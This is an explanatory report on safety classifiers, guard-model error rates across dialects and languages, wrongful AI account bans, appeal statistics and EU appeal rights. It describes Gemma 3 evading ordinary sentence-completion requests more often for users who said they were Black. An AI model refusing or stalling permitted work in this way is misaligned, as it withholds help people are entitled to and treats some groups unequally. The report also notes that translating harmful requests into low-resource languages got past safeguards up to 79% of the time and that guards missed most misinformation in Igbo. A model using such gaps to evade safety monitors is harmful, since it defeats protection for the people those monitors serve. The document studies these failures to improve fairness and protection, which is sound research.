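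One of the models, Qwen3-VL, never refused. The other, Gemma 3, often failed to complete the sentence, usually because it evaded the task by asking for the full prompt or changing the subject. It evaded 630 requests, or about 29%, when the user said he was Black, compared with 95 for plain requests in standard English, 116 for requests in African American English and 16 for requests in Singaporean English.

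Haq and Saldías call the low numbers a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that writing in a dialect gets a request past the model's safeguards. For African American English, this is true only when compared with users who stated an identity. The model evaded requests in the dialect slightly more often than it evaded the plain request.

Stating any identity seems to have caused problems, since the introductions for White and Singaporean users together produced another 848 evasions. The fairest comparison is therefore between introductions that differ by a single word. In the researchers' statistical model, replacing "White" with "Black" raised the chance of a failed answer by 7.5 percentage points.

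It is less clear that safety training caused these failures. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and asking a user for the rest of an unfinished sentence can be reasonable. Whatever the cause, users who said they were Black had to ask again more often.

Few people state their race before asking a question, but Haq and Saldías point out that assistants can remember such details from earlier conversations. Anthropic's checks also cover stored memory, so in principle, mentioning an identity once could affect how a classifier scores that user's later requests. Neither Haq and Saldías's study nor the one on GPT-3.5 tested this.

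### Languages with weaker protection

In languages with little training data, monitors often miss misuse. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Khan, Dogan and colleagues wrote requests for articles that spread false claims and translated them into eight languages. They ran more than 80,000 requests per language through Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model. Since every request was for misinformation, a perfect guard would have flagged them all.

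| Language | Requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

The guard caught a far smaller share of requests in Igbo, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria, than in the other languages, but its catch rate wasn't highest in English. It missed more than half of the English requests too, partly because its rules have no category for many kinds of falsehood, such as a false claim about job numbers.

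The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Igbo speakers also get fewer false positives. They might, since a guard that flags few requests overall would also flag few from honest users. In that case, its mistakes would harm people who read and believe the false articles.

Attackers can also use a translation tool to exploit weak safeguards in languages they don't speak. Sabadin and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past a widely used model's safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English.

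Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in eleven languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences, which included indirect hate without slurs and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to object to it. The table gives results for two open guard models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
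|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards miss so much hate in this form of Hindi that they give its speakers little protection, even though their false positive rates are lowest for Hindi. A simple list of offensive words flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, but it also missed all of the hate because its Hindi entries were in a different script.

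PolyGuard made both kinds of error more often in Arabic than in English. Moving the threshold for Arabic would reduce one kind only by increasing the other, so to fix both, its developers would need a model that understands Arabic better.

Larger models haven't solved this so far. In nine of the languages, Qwen3Guard 8B was much better at telling hate from harmless sentences than a version less than a tenth its size. In Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters, both versions did little better than guessing, so the gap between languages was wider with the larger version.

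All these rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult. The guards are also meant to screen chatbot requests, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds online safety systems, though they didn't test its products.

### Which error depends on the guard

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to ten African languages. The researchers built harmful and harmless prompts around the same local scenarios, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. An Amharic speaker could therefore find a service too strict or too lax, depending on which guard the company uses.

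Closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made far fewer errors of both kinds on the same task. That is encouraging for people who use those companies' own products, but the test measured how well the models can classify prompts when asked and didn't cover the filters the companies actually run.

Azime and colleagues also found that weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests because their replies were garbled or incomplete. Counting every unhelpful reply as a refusal would make this failure look like good protection. It would also overlook the harm to honest users, who presumably get equally poor replies to harmless questions.

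### Balancing the training data

If a classifier misreads a dialect because it has seen too few harmless examples of it, adding more to its training data should help. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining the type of model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share in standard English. The table shows how far the false-positive rate in the dialects differed from the rate in standard English, averaged over ten training runs.

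| Training data | Average difference in false-positive rate | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard English | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99% standard English | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points | almost 100% |

The model trained only on standard English averaged 95% accuracy, so a developer who checked only the average would probably have been satisfied.

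Dialect data equal to 1% of the training set was enough to remove the gap. The set held roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 40, or eight for each dialect. The repair would probably be harder in practice. GPT-5.4 wrote both the training and the test prompts, and a classifier may need only a few examples to learn how one model imitates a dialect, whereas real speakers vary much more.

When dialect examples are scarce, a developer can show the model the same ones more often. Kim and colleagues divided the prompts into twelve groups, separating harmful from harmless prompts in each of six varieties of English, and drew about equally from every group during training. When 99.5% of the training data was standard English, this *group-balanced sampling* cut the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points.

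They also tried combining the same sampling with a training objective that concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. This reduced the gap to 2.9 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the sampling. Results varied so much between training runs that even the benefit of sampling is uncertain at this level of imbalance.

Including both harmful and harmless examples in a dialect matters as much as including the dialect at all. If most of the Yoruba text in a training set consists of attacks translated to get around a filter, the classifier can learn to treat Yoruba itself as suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to prevent this by including each of 46 languages in both the harmful and the harmless examples.

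Training on local data can also make up for a model's small size. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on prompts from African settings, in English and African languages. It performed about as well as a version of ShieldGemma more than 30 times larger. Local companies can afford to run a model this small, but someone still has to pay native speakers to check the data.

### What nobody has measured

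None of these studies measured whether the misuse monitors that protect Claude or ChatGPT make more errors on some dialects than on others. Kim and colleagues couldn't test the filters of commercial image generators because those filters are proprietary. The closest evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's moderation tool, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT. Those tests were about hateful or disturbing content, so they don't show whether a harmless question about chemistry or computer security is more likely to be blocked if the user asks it in African American English.

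As with specialists, a low average could hide a gap of this kind. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.10% of exchanges in one dialect, which makes up 5% of traffic, and 0.05% of all other exchanges. The average is only 0.0525%, but a speaker of the dialect has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken block in 1,000 exchanges, compared with 39% for other users, if exchanges are independent.

Outsiders would struggle to detect this even with full access to the classifier. They would need about 47,000 harmless exchanges from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference between 0.05% and 0.10%, according to the standard formula for comparing two rates. Most of the tests in this section used between a few hundred and a few thousand prompts per dialect or language.

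Small tests can also make a fair system look unfair. Sabadin and colleagues considered a filter with the same 10% error rate in ten languages, tested on 100 sentences in each. They calculated that the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance alone.

A company could get large enough samples from its own traffic, but it would first have to work out which dialect each user writes in. Software that does this also makes mistakes, and many users would object to a company recording a guess about their ethnic background. The company could instead recruit volunteers who say which dialect they speak and agree to let researchers check whether the filter was right to flag them.

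## Wrongful account bans

A user banned by mistake can no longer get answers and loses anything stored in the account. Sometimes the reason for the ban has nothing to do with what the user asked.

### Routes to a ban

The slowest route to a ban is a build-up of flags on a user's requests. Anthropic says it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and it can ban them if they continue. OpenAI lists ignoring warnings as one of its grounds for a ban.

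Counting flags in this way magnifies differences in error rates. Suppose a company bans anyone who collects three flags in a month, and two users each have 1,000 harmless exchanges in that time. The classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of the first user's exchanges, but 0.5% of the second's because she works in security. If m is the expected number of mistaken flags (0.5 for the first user and 5 for the second), the chance of a ban is:

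1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The risk of a ban is about 1.4% for the first user and 88% for the second, so a tenfold difference in error rate becomes a sixtyfold difference in risk. The threshold of three is an assumption, and human reviewers should catch some of these mistakes before anyone loses an account.

A single serious flag may be enough for a ban, since OpenAI promises warnings only for "certain policy violations". In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe describes losing an account after pasting job applicants' résumés into ChatGPT. The poster recruits penetration testers, so the résumés mentioned things like "exploit development". OpenAI gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason for the ban. The poster blamed the résumés, but OpenAI staff moved the case to a private support ticket without confirming this, so the story remains unverified.

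Other bans, such as those under Anthropic's location rules, depend on who seems to be using the account and how. OpenAI's grounds for a ban include sharing an account, getting around access restrictions and failing to complete a required identity check. The company may also temporarily suspend an account if it suspects a break-in.

An account can also come under suspicion because of an apparent link to another account. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a ChatGPT subscriber whom OpenAI accused of being linked to a previously closed account, but who denied ever having a second account. In the forum post *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a user reported that another account with the same email domain stopped working at the same time as theirs. A more accurate request classifier wouldn't prevent these mistakes, and users can't avoid them by being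 careful about what they write.

### Why a ban costs more than a refusal

People keep personal writing and records of their work in these accounts. 凤凰网 mentions a banned user who lost access to notes and diaries. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student said the account held debugging sessions, discussions of papers and notes on experiments. *Account Deactivated in Error* describes the ban of Balakhonov, a developer in Britain whose applications relied on OpenAI's models, so the ban could also affect people who used his software.

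A ban hurts many abusers much less than it hurts honest users banned by mistake. A spammer who opened an account yesterday has no history to lose and may have other accounts ready. An honest user of three years can lose three years of work, and if she opens a new account, the company may treat that as an attempt to evade the ban.

### OpenAI's mass suspension of 5 June

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI reported account access problems on its status page, then acknowledged that a fault had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored access, then repaired the subscriptions and credits that the suspensions had disrupted. The affected users received an email. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326*, a monitoring service's copy of the timeline, lists the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes.

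OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had suspended or what had gone wrong. But it restored them quickly, probably because one fault had affected them all and the company could restore them together.

People who weren't clearly part of the incident had a harder time. The student said OpenAI had banned him at 17:53 UTC that day, which may fall within the incident, depending on the time zone of the published timeline. Days later he was still waiting for a reply. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked whether anyone had at least recovered their data. Staff confirmed the fault and told users who were still locked out to open a support ticket.

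Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, made a more serious complaint. The user appealed immediately, was rejected, and believed the rejection then excluded the account from the general fix. Support wrote that it couldn't override a final decision, and that this was frustrating "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

A staff member later replied that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. If so, the fault didn't cause the ban, although the ban could still have been wrong for another reason. Support's message suggests that an early appeal could have caused the problem for someone, but this case doesn't show that it did.

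### Two waves that OpenAI did not explain

Complaints rose again around 25 June. This time, OpenAI's status page, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), mentioned only cancelled subscriptions, a problem that took about ten hours to fix. However, several users in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reported losing their whole accounts between 24 and 26 June. Staff said they were investigating the bans but gave no cause.

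At least one of these bans seems to have been a mistake. A user in the thread got the account back, with an email from OpenAI saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" access. The other bans may have had different causes. One user blamed a billing fault at Google Play, while another said OpenAI had cited cyber abuse, a reason it seems unlikely to give for a billing fault.

Two people in the thread said they had passed OpenAI's verification for security work. Their verified status evidently didn't protect their accounts.

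The next wave came on 7 and 8 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), OpenAI did not publish a cause or the total number of accounts closed.

*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's mass account bans mostly hit shared accounts, accounts whose owners had resold free credits, and subscriptions from countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and Egypt. Many of these bans may have been correct under OpenAI's terms. But some banned users, including one who used the free version to read academic papers, said they had never shared or resold anything.

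A few days earlier, OpenAI had begun limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. 机器之心 mentions this as a possible cause but says it is speculating. If that is the cause, families and small offices that share a computer or a company card would be among the users most likely to be banned by mistake.

凤凰网 describes a banned subscriber who belonged to OpenAI's security access programme and protected his account with a physical key. He suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had triggered the ban. VPNs hide a user's real location, and people use them for privacy as well as to evade country restrictions.

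机器之心 also recounts an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Eleven days later, OpenAI apologised, restored the account and wrote that it had never prohibited reverse engineering, so the ban was wrong by the company's own rules. The ban lasted about a hundred times as long as the June incident, in which OpenAI could fix many accounts at once.

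### Google's suspensions over a tool

Google's bans in February 2026 had a clearer cause. Subscribers to Antigravity, its AI coding platform, had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. This let OpenClaw use subscriptions that Google had priced for its own tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that people on a $250-a-month plan lost access without a warning email.

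Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that "malicious usage" had badly slowed the service, according to VentureBeat. He conceded that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the rules. The monitor seems to have correctly flagged the usage Google was looking for, at least in most cases. Google's mistake was to treat customers who had misunderstood a rule as deliberate abusers. A warning might have stopped many of them with little trouble.

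Several users said they could no longer get into their Google accounts, which for many people would also mean losing their email, but Google said it had cut off access only to Antigravity.

Google staff soon announced a "system-wide automated unban". The rule didn't change, and staff repeated in the thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING* that using OpenClaw this way could lead to suspension or termination.

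Some people were soon locked out again. In the forum post *Appeal*, a user wrote that Google restored his account in three days, after he accepted the rule about outside tools, but then suspended him again. He concluded that the real cause was a different add-on, which sent automatic messages to reset his usage limit. He had broken the rules, but he removed the wrong tool because he didn't know which one had triggered the first suspension.

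In *Urgent*, Shen reported a second ban on 3 March and insisted that he didn't use any third-party tools, though he had written in his first message that he might have used OpenClaw. He may have since stopped using it, but an outsider can't tell from the thread whether the second ban was a mistake.

### When one decision cuts off a company

Anthropic had a similar dispute over subscriptions. In early April, it stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run outside agents such as OpenClaw, which use far more computing power than ordinary chats (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). On 10 April, it suspended Peter Steinberger, who had created OpenClaw and since joined OpenAI. *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that the notice cited "suspicious activity" and that he regained access within hours, after his post about the suspension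 attracted attention.

A week later, on 17 April, Anthropic cut off all of Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, by suspending more than 60 Claude accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's email didn't say which rule Belo had broken, and Belo could respond only through an online form. Staff lost their past conversations and the connections between Claude and their other software. Access returned after 15 hours, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* also reports that the suspension was a false positive.

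A company that counts wrongful decisions would record one mistake here, even though more than 60 people couldn't work normally. Large customers also have more people who could trigger a flag. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of triggering a wrongful suspension, and one suspension closes every account at a firm, then an employee at a 60-person firm has about a 6% chance of being locked out in a given year, about 60 times the chance for someone with a personal account.

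An unverified post suggests that a ban can also leave a company unable to manage a service it still pays for. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology firm lost access to Claude at once. Each was emailed separately, so the poster first looked for the cause in their own recent activity. The firm's software could still use Claude through a separate account, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for that account, but the administrators couldn't log in to check usage or spending. After a day and a half, they had heard nothing.

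Belo and Steinberger got their accounts back after widely seen public complaints. Tom's Hardware says it is impossible to know whether the publicity led to Belo's reinstatement. If it did, customers without an audience would wait longer for the same correction.

Clearer notices can prevent some of the confusion. For example, Anthropic now tells users when their organisation is "on hold" but their own account is in good standing, and gives them a button to request a review.

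### Adults mistaken for children

Claude is only for adults, and Anthropic looks for users who seem to be under 18. In December 2025, it announced that it would disable accounts it had identified as belonging to minors, partly from what heise online's *Youth protection* calls "subtle signs". Such signs are weak evidence, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that no single age signal is sufficient.

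If 2% of a million users are minors, and a detector flags 80% of minors and 1% of adults, it would flag 16,000 minors and wrongly flag 9,800 adults. Adults would own almost four in ten of the flagged accounts. These rates are assumptions, since Anthropic hasn't published its own.

An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor may have to prove their age. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic added ID checks through an outside firm, Persona, in April 2026. According to the Miami Herald, an Anthropic engineer said the checks applied to a small group of users with flagged accounts and let them contest the flag. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the same proof of identity as the company's cybersecurity programme and excludes digital IDs and student cards. Persona holds the submitted images, and Anthropic can view them when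 reviewing an appeal.

Proving their age is harder for some adults than for others. In *Help with age verification*, posted on a forum for blind and partially sighted people, Seamus (2026), a user with low vision, reported that Claude had paused their account because it was thought to be a child's. The face-check app worked with a screen reader, but the user struggled to position their face for the camera, and the check kept failing.

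Mistakes can also start outside Anthropic. Some US states now require app stores to pass users' ages to app developers. If the store lists an adult as a minor, Claude's mobile app locks them out. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Anthropic can't correct the store's record.

OpenAI accepts teenagers, so it can respond more mildly. An adult misclassified as a minor keeps the account but gets a version of ChatGPT with limits on topics such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. They can lift the limits with a selfie or an ID. However, OpenAI does close accounts that miss a required verification deadline, which is 60 days in Italy. With the same error rate, most misjudged adults would lose some conversations under OpenAI's approach rather than the whole account.

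### Notice, data and refunds

What people can recover after a ban differs between the companies:

| Company | Notice | Stored data | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Email, though some users say they never got one | Help page on bans mentions no export | Help page on bans mentions no refund |
| Anthropic | Email, which in Belo's case named no specific rule | Users can export data themselves, with limits for some violations | One user reports two refunds |
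| Google (Antigravity) | No warning email, according to users | Google says it left other services open | Reinstatement notice mentions no refund |

An email about a ban may not explain the specific reason for it. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a user described a notice from OpenAI that mentioned activity its policies didn't permit, without specifying the activity. Access had ended immediately, so the user couldn't save anything first.

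Anthropic's export option is better in principle, but it didn't help Amir6, whose unverified story appears in *None-US Claude users*. Anthropic reportedly suspended this user in June under its rules on supported countries and refunded the subscription and unused credits. The export file was about 235 bytes long and contained details such as a name and phone number, but no conversations. Amir6 had saved copies of important chats separately. The case shows why people may value their conversations more than a refund.

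Refunds are also more complicated when someone subscribes through an app store, because the company that bans the account doesn't control the payment. In *How can I get a refund for a ChatGPT Pro subscription* (2025), a user banned by OpenAI said Apple had twice refused to return the money.

Getting an account back doesn't always restore the subscription either. The user who received OpenAI's apology in June had paid on the 7th and lost access on the 25th, but came back to a free account. If the payment covered a month, about 12 days remained when the user lost access.

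### What complaints reveal about frequency

Forum posts show how a ban can affect someone, and they sometimes prompt a company to confirm a mistake, but they reveal very little about how often mistakes happen. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A few dozen angry posts would be consistent with 1,450 mistaken bans, if one in 1,000 was wrong, or with 145,000, if one in ten was.

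The posts are also a poor sample of wrongful bans. People who use an account for work have more reason to complain, whereas someone who asked for a recipe once a month may switch to another chatbot. Some posters will have broken the rules without admitting it or, like the Antigravity user with the add-on, without knowing it.

Many reports of bans at around the same time don't necessarily mean that a platform has made a large-scale mistake. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber who lost an account on 25 June searched for similar cases, found many, and suspected that OpenAI had made such a mistake. The subscriber may be right, especially since OpenAI admitted at least one error from that day. But Anthropic's total works out to nearly 8,000 bans a day, and if OpenAI bans people at a similar rate, someone who searches after a correct ban will also find plenty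 of others from the same week.

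## Appeals and what their results reveal

A successful appeal is better evidence of a wrongful ban than a forum post, because the company has reviewed its own records and changed its decision. Anthropic publishes how many appeals it receives and how many succeed. In the first half of 2026 it reversed 42,000 bans, far more than in any earlier period. The total number of wrongful bans could be somewhat lower than that or many times higher.

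### How to appeal a ban

A banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so someone who signed up with a former employer's email address may be unable to reach it. Anthropic gives the case to its Safeguards team, which enforces the company's rules. The company sets no deadline for a reply and warns that replies currently take longer than normal. Users who want to contest a warning have to send an email rather than use the form.

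OpenAI tells users to check its email notice for the reason for its decision, the next steps, and an appeal link. People who can't find the link can fill in a form. OpenAI asks them to explain why the decision was a mistake, which is hard if the notice gives only a broad category such as "Cyber Abuse". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that the company may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices. This could discourage appeals from users who have only received a warning, since they have more to lose than users who are already banned.

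According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, people who lose access to their Google account can sign in to see an explanation and start an appeal. For some violations, Google considers at most two appeals. If Google restricts users for misusing its AI products, they can appeal through a link in the notice, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the Google account itself, so the result of an appeal may affect more than access to a chatbot.

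| Company | Where to appeal | Who reviews | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Form, after logging in | Safeguards team | None stated |
| OpenAI | Link in the notice, or a form | A human agent | Some users report a final rejection after one appeal |
| Google | After signing in, or through a link in the notice | A Google reviewer for second appeals | Two appeals for some violations |

Google mentions a reviewer only for the second appeal, so software may decide some first appeals. OpenAI's entry comes from its EU transparency report for 2024, in which OpenAI states that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations.

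Some users doubt this. The recruiter tanwe, who lost an account after pasting in résumés, received a rejection that ruled out further appeals and used wording other users had quoted. In the forum post *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a writer of adult romance reported that an appeal was rejected after about 15 minutes. OpenAI had closed the account under its rules on child sexual abuse material, though the writer said every character in the sexual scenes was at least 22.

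Neither story shows that software made the decision, since a human reviewer can also send a standard reply. But 15 minutes is too short to read a long account history. A reviewer who sees only the flagged passages may repeat the classifier's mistake, because both lack the same context.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's figures go back to the second half of 2024. The percentages below use the company's rounded totals.

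| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that succeed in reversing the original decision. Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew almost eightfold, while successful appeals grew about 25-fold. If the overturn rate had stayed at 3.3%, only about 13,000 appeals would have succeeded in early 2026.

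Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. It may have made more mistakes, for example by using more sensitive detectors to catch more accounts. But reviewers may also have become better at spotting mistakes or more willing to believe users.

The mix of bans could also affect how many appeals succeed. An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a child can prove their age with an ID, but a security tester has to convince a reviewer that her intentions were good. Anthropic announced the closure of suspected minors' accounts in December 2025. If its totals include those accounts, appeals that are easy to win may have become more common.

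A change in what Anthropic counts is a less likely explanation. In August 2025, Anthropic described its bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed its terms of service and supported-region rules. But it used this broader description for the second half of 2025, when the overturn rate was still about 3%.

The true success rate for appeals in early 2026 may be higher than 10.6%, because Anthropic may not have decided every appeal by the end of June. If a quarter were still open, about 14% of the decided appeals succeeded.

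### Why the total is so uncertain

About 11 million of the banned accounts produced no appeal. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be:

11.4 million × 10.6% ≈ 1.2 million wrongful bans

It is tempting to treat 42,000 as the minimum and 1.2 million as the maximum, but neither is a reliable bound. The total depends on how many wrongly banned people appeal and how often reviewers recognise that they are right:

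wrongful bans ≈ 42,000 ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic publishes neither share. The table shows how much the answer changes with different assumptions.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 |
| 10% | 80% | 525,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million |
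| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million |

The estimate of 1.2 million assumes that wrongly banned people appeal no more often than anyone else and that reviewers never reject a valid appeal. Wrongly banned people probably appeal more often, since they have a better case and often more to lose, which would make the true total lower. But reviewers surely reject some valid appeals, which would raise it.

The number of wrongful bans could also be lower than 42,000, because reviewers can restore accounts that did break the rules, by mistake or to give someone a second chance. If reviewers recognised every wrongful ban but also restored 5% of the rule-breakers who appealed, only about 23,000 of the 42,000 successful appeals would have come from people who had done nothing wrong.

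The figure of 1.2 million wrongful bans could also be too high because many of the banned accounts may be throwaways that spammers expect to lose. If 11 million of the 11.4 million bans correctly closed such accounts, at most 400,000 bans could have been wrongful.

The appeal figures give some reason to doubt such an extreme split. The company received 398,000 appeals, so either nearly all the owners of those 400,000 other accounts appealed, or many spammers did too. And if the additional bans in 2026 had mostly hit accounts that nobody cared about, the share of bans appealed should have fallen sharply, but it stayed at about 3.5%. This evidence is weak, however, because spammers can fill in appeal forms automatically.

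Only 0.37% of Anthropic's bans were overturned on appeal, and most of the rest stood because nobody challenged them. Some people with a good case never see the email about the ban, can't work out which rule they supposedly broke, or don't expect anyone to listen.

Appeal statistics also leave out mistakes that a company corrects without an appeal. When OpenAI restored the accounts that a fault had suspended in June, users didn't have to appeal, so a count of successful appeals would miss most of those errors.

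### What a random audit would add

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans from scratch, whether or not anyone appealed them. Suppose reviewers examined 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans and found 40 mistakes, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.7%, which implies between 170,000 and 310,000 wrongful bans. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 105,000 to 2.4 million.

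The reviewers shouldn't know whether the user appealed or how high the classifier's score was, since either could influence them. If two reviewers judged each case independently, the company would also learn how often they disagree.

An audit could measure the harm mistaken bans cause as well as how often they happen. The auditors could record how old each account was, whether its owner paid for it, and which rule led to the ban. They could then distinguish throwaway accounts from accounts that held years of work, and see whether location bans, for example, are wrong more often than bans for hacking. To study small groups, such as users of a rarely spoken language, the company would need to sample more of their bans than a random draw would provide.

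Some wrongful bans look correct until the user explains the flagged activity. An account that several people seem to share may belong to someone who travels a lot, and a conversation full of exploit code may come from an authorised security test. The auditors would therefore have to contact some of the banned users, including those who never appealed.

### Legal rights in the European Union

In the European Union, some users have a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. These rights come mainly from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which imposes different duties on different kinds of service. The table follows the outline of the act by EMR (2022), a German institute for media law.

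| Kind of service | What it owes users |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary service | Terms that explain how it moderates content |
| Hosting service, which stores information for users | A statement of reasons (Article 17) |
| Online platform, which also spreads users' information to the public | An internal complaint system (Article 20) and outside dispute settlement (Article 21) |

The act exempts micro and small enterprises from the duties in the last row. According to a European Parliament summary, the terms must cover the grounds for restrictions, any use of algorithms and human review, and the procedure for complaints.

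In a statement of reasons, the company must specify the restriction, the facts behind it and the rule it applied. It must also disclose whether it made the decision automatically and explain how the user can contest it. A notice like the one Belo received from Anthropic, which named no rule, would not meet this duty wherever it applies.

Under Article 20, a platform must review a contested decision promptly and can't leave the outcome to software alone. If the user is still unhappy, she can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that this usually costs her little or nothing, and that the platform pays the fees if she wins. The body can't force the platform to comply, but both sides must deal with it in good faith, and the user can also go to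 court.

Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, challenged the social network X after it restricted his account in 2023. He had criticised a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material, and X's automated system flagged his post as a possible violation of its rules on child abuse. He learned of the restriction only when other users told him they couldn't find his account.

The Amsterdam District Court rejected X's argument that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act didn't apply because the restriction affected a user's whole account rather than one post. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* describes the July 2024 ruling as apparently the first to award damages under the act. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the court also found that X's help centre didn't allow effective communication with users. OpenAI's contact point for EU users is an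 AI chat, though they can also phone.

### What these rights have achieved on social media

Social media companies have had to offer these appeals for longer than AI companies, and to far more people. In two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

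Anthropic's overturn rate of 10.6% isn't comparable with the 30% figure, which covers removed posts and other restrictions as well as closed accounts. Rates also differ enormously between services. Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms reversed 39.1% of complaints in the second half of 2025, excluding those with no published outcome. YouTube reversed 9.6% and the online retailer SHEIN 93.5%. These rates depend on how readily reviewers reverse decisions as well as how accurate the first decisions were, so a low rate can result from few mistakes or from reviewers who uphold almost every decision.

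Platforms also suspend users for making manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million of these suspensions in those six months, almost all at YouTube. If some of the complaints were justified, users lost the chance to correct a mistake because the platform wrongly judged their complaints unfounded.

Very few users go on to appeal to an outside body. Users submitted about 15,000 such disputes in the same half-year, and platforms lost 85.5% of those that reached a decision. Users can win by default when a platform doesn't provide the content in dispute, so a loss doesn't always mean the platform's decision was wrong.

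Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. It ruled against the platform in 88% of them, but most of those rulings were default decisions. In cases where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

Disputes over account suspensions fared worst. The Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 that it had the authority to decide, but obtained the relevant content in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those. In other cases, platforms said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. The 35% figure could be misleading if platforms were more willing to hand over content when they expected to win.

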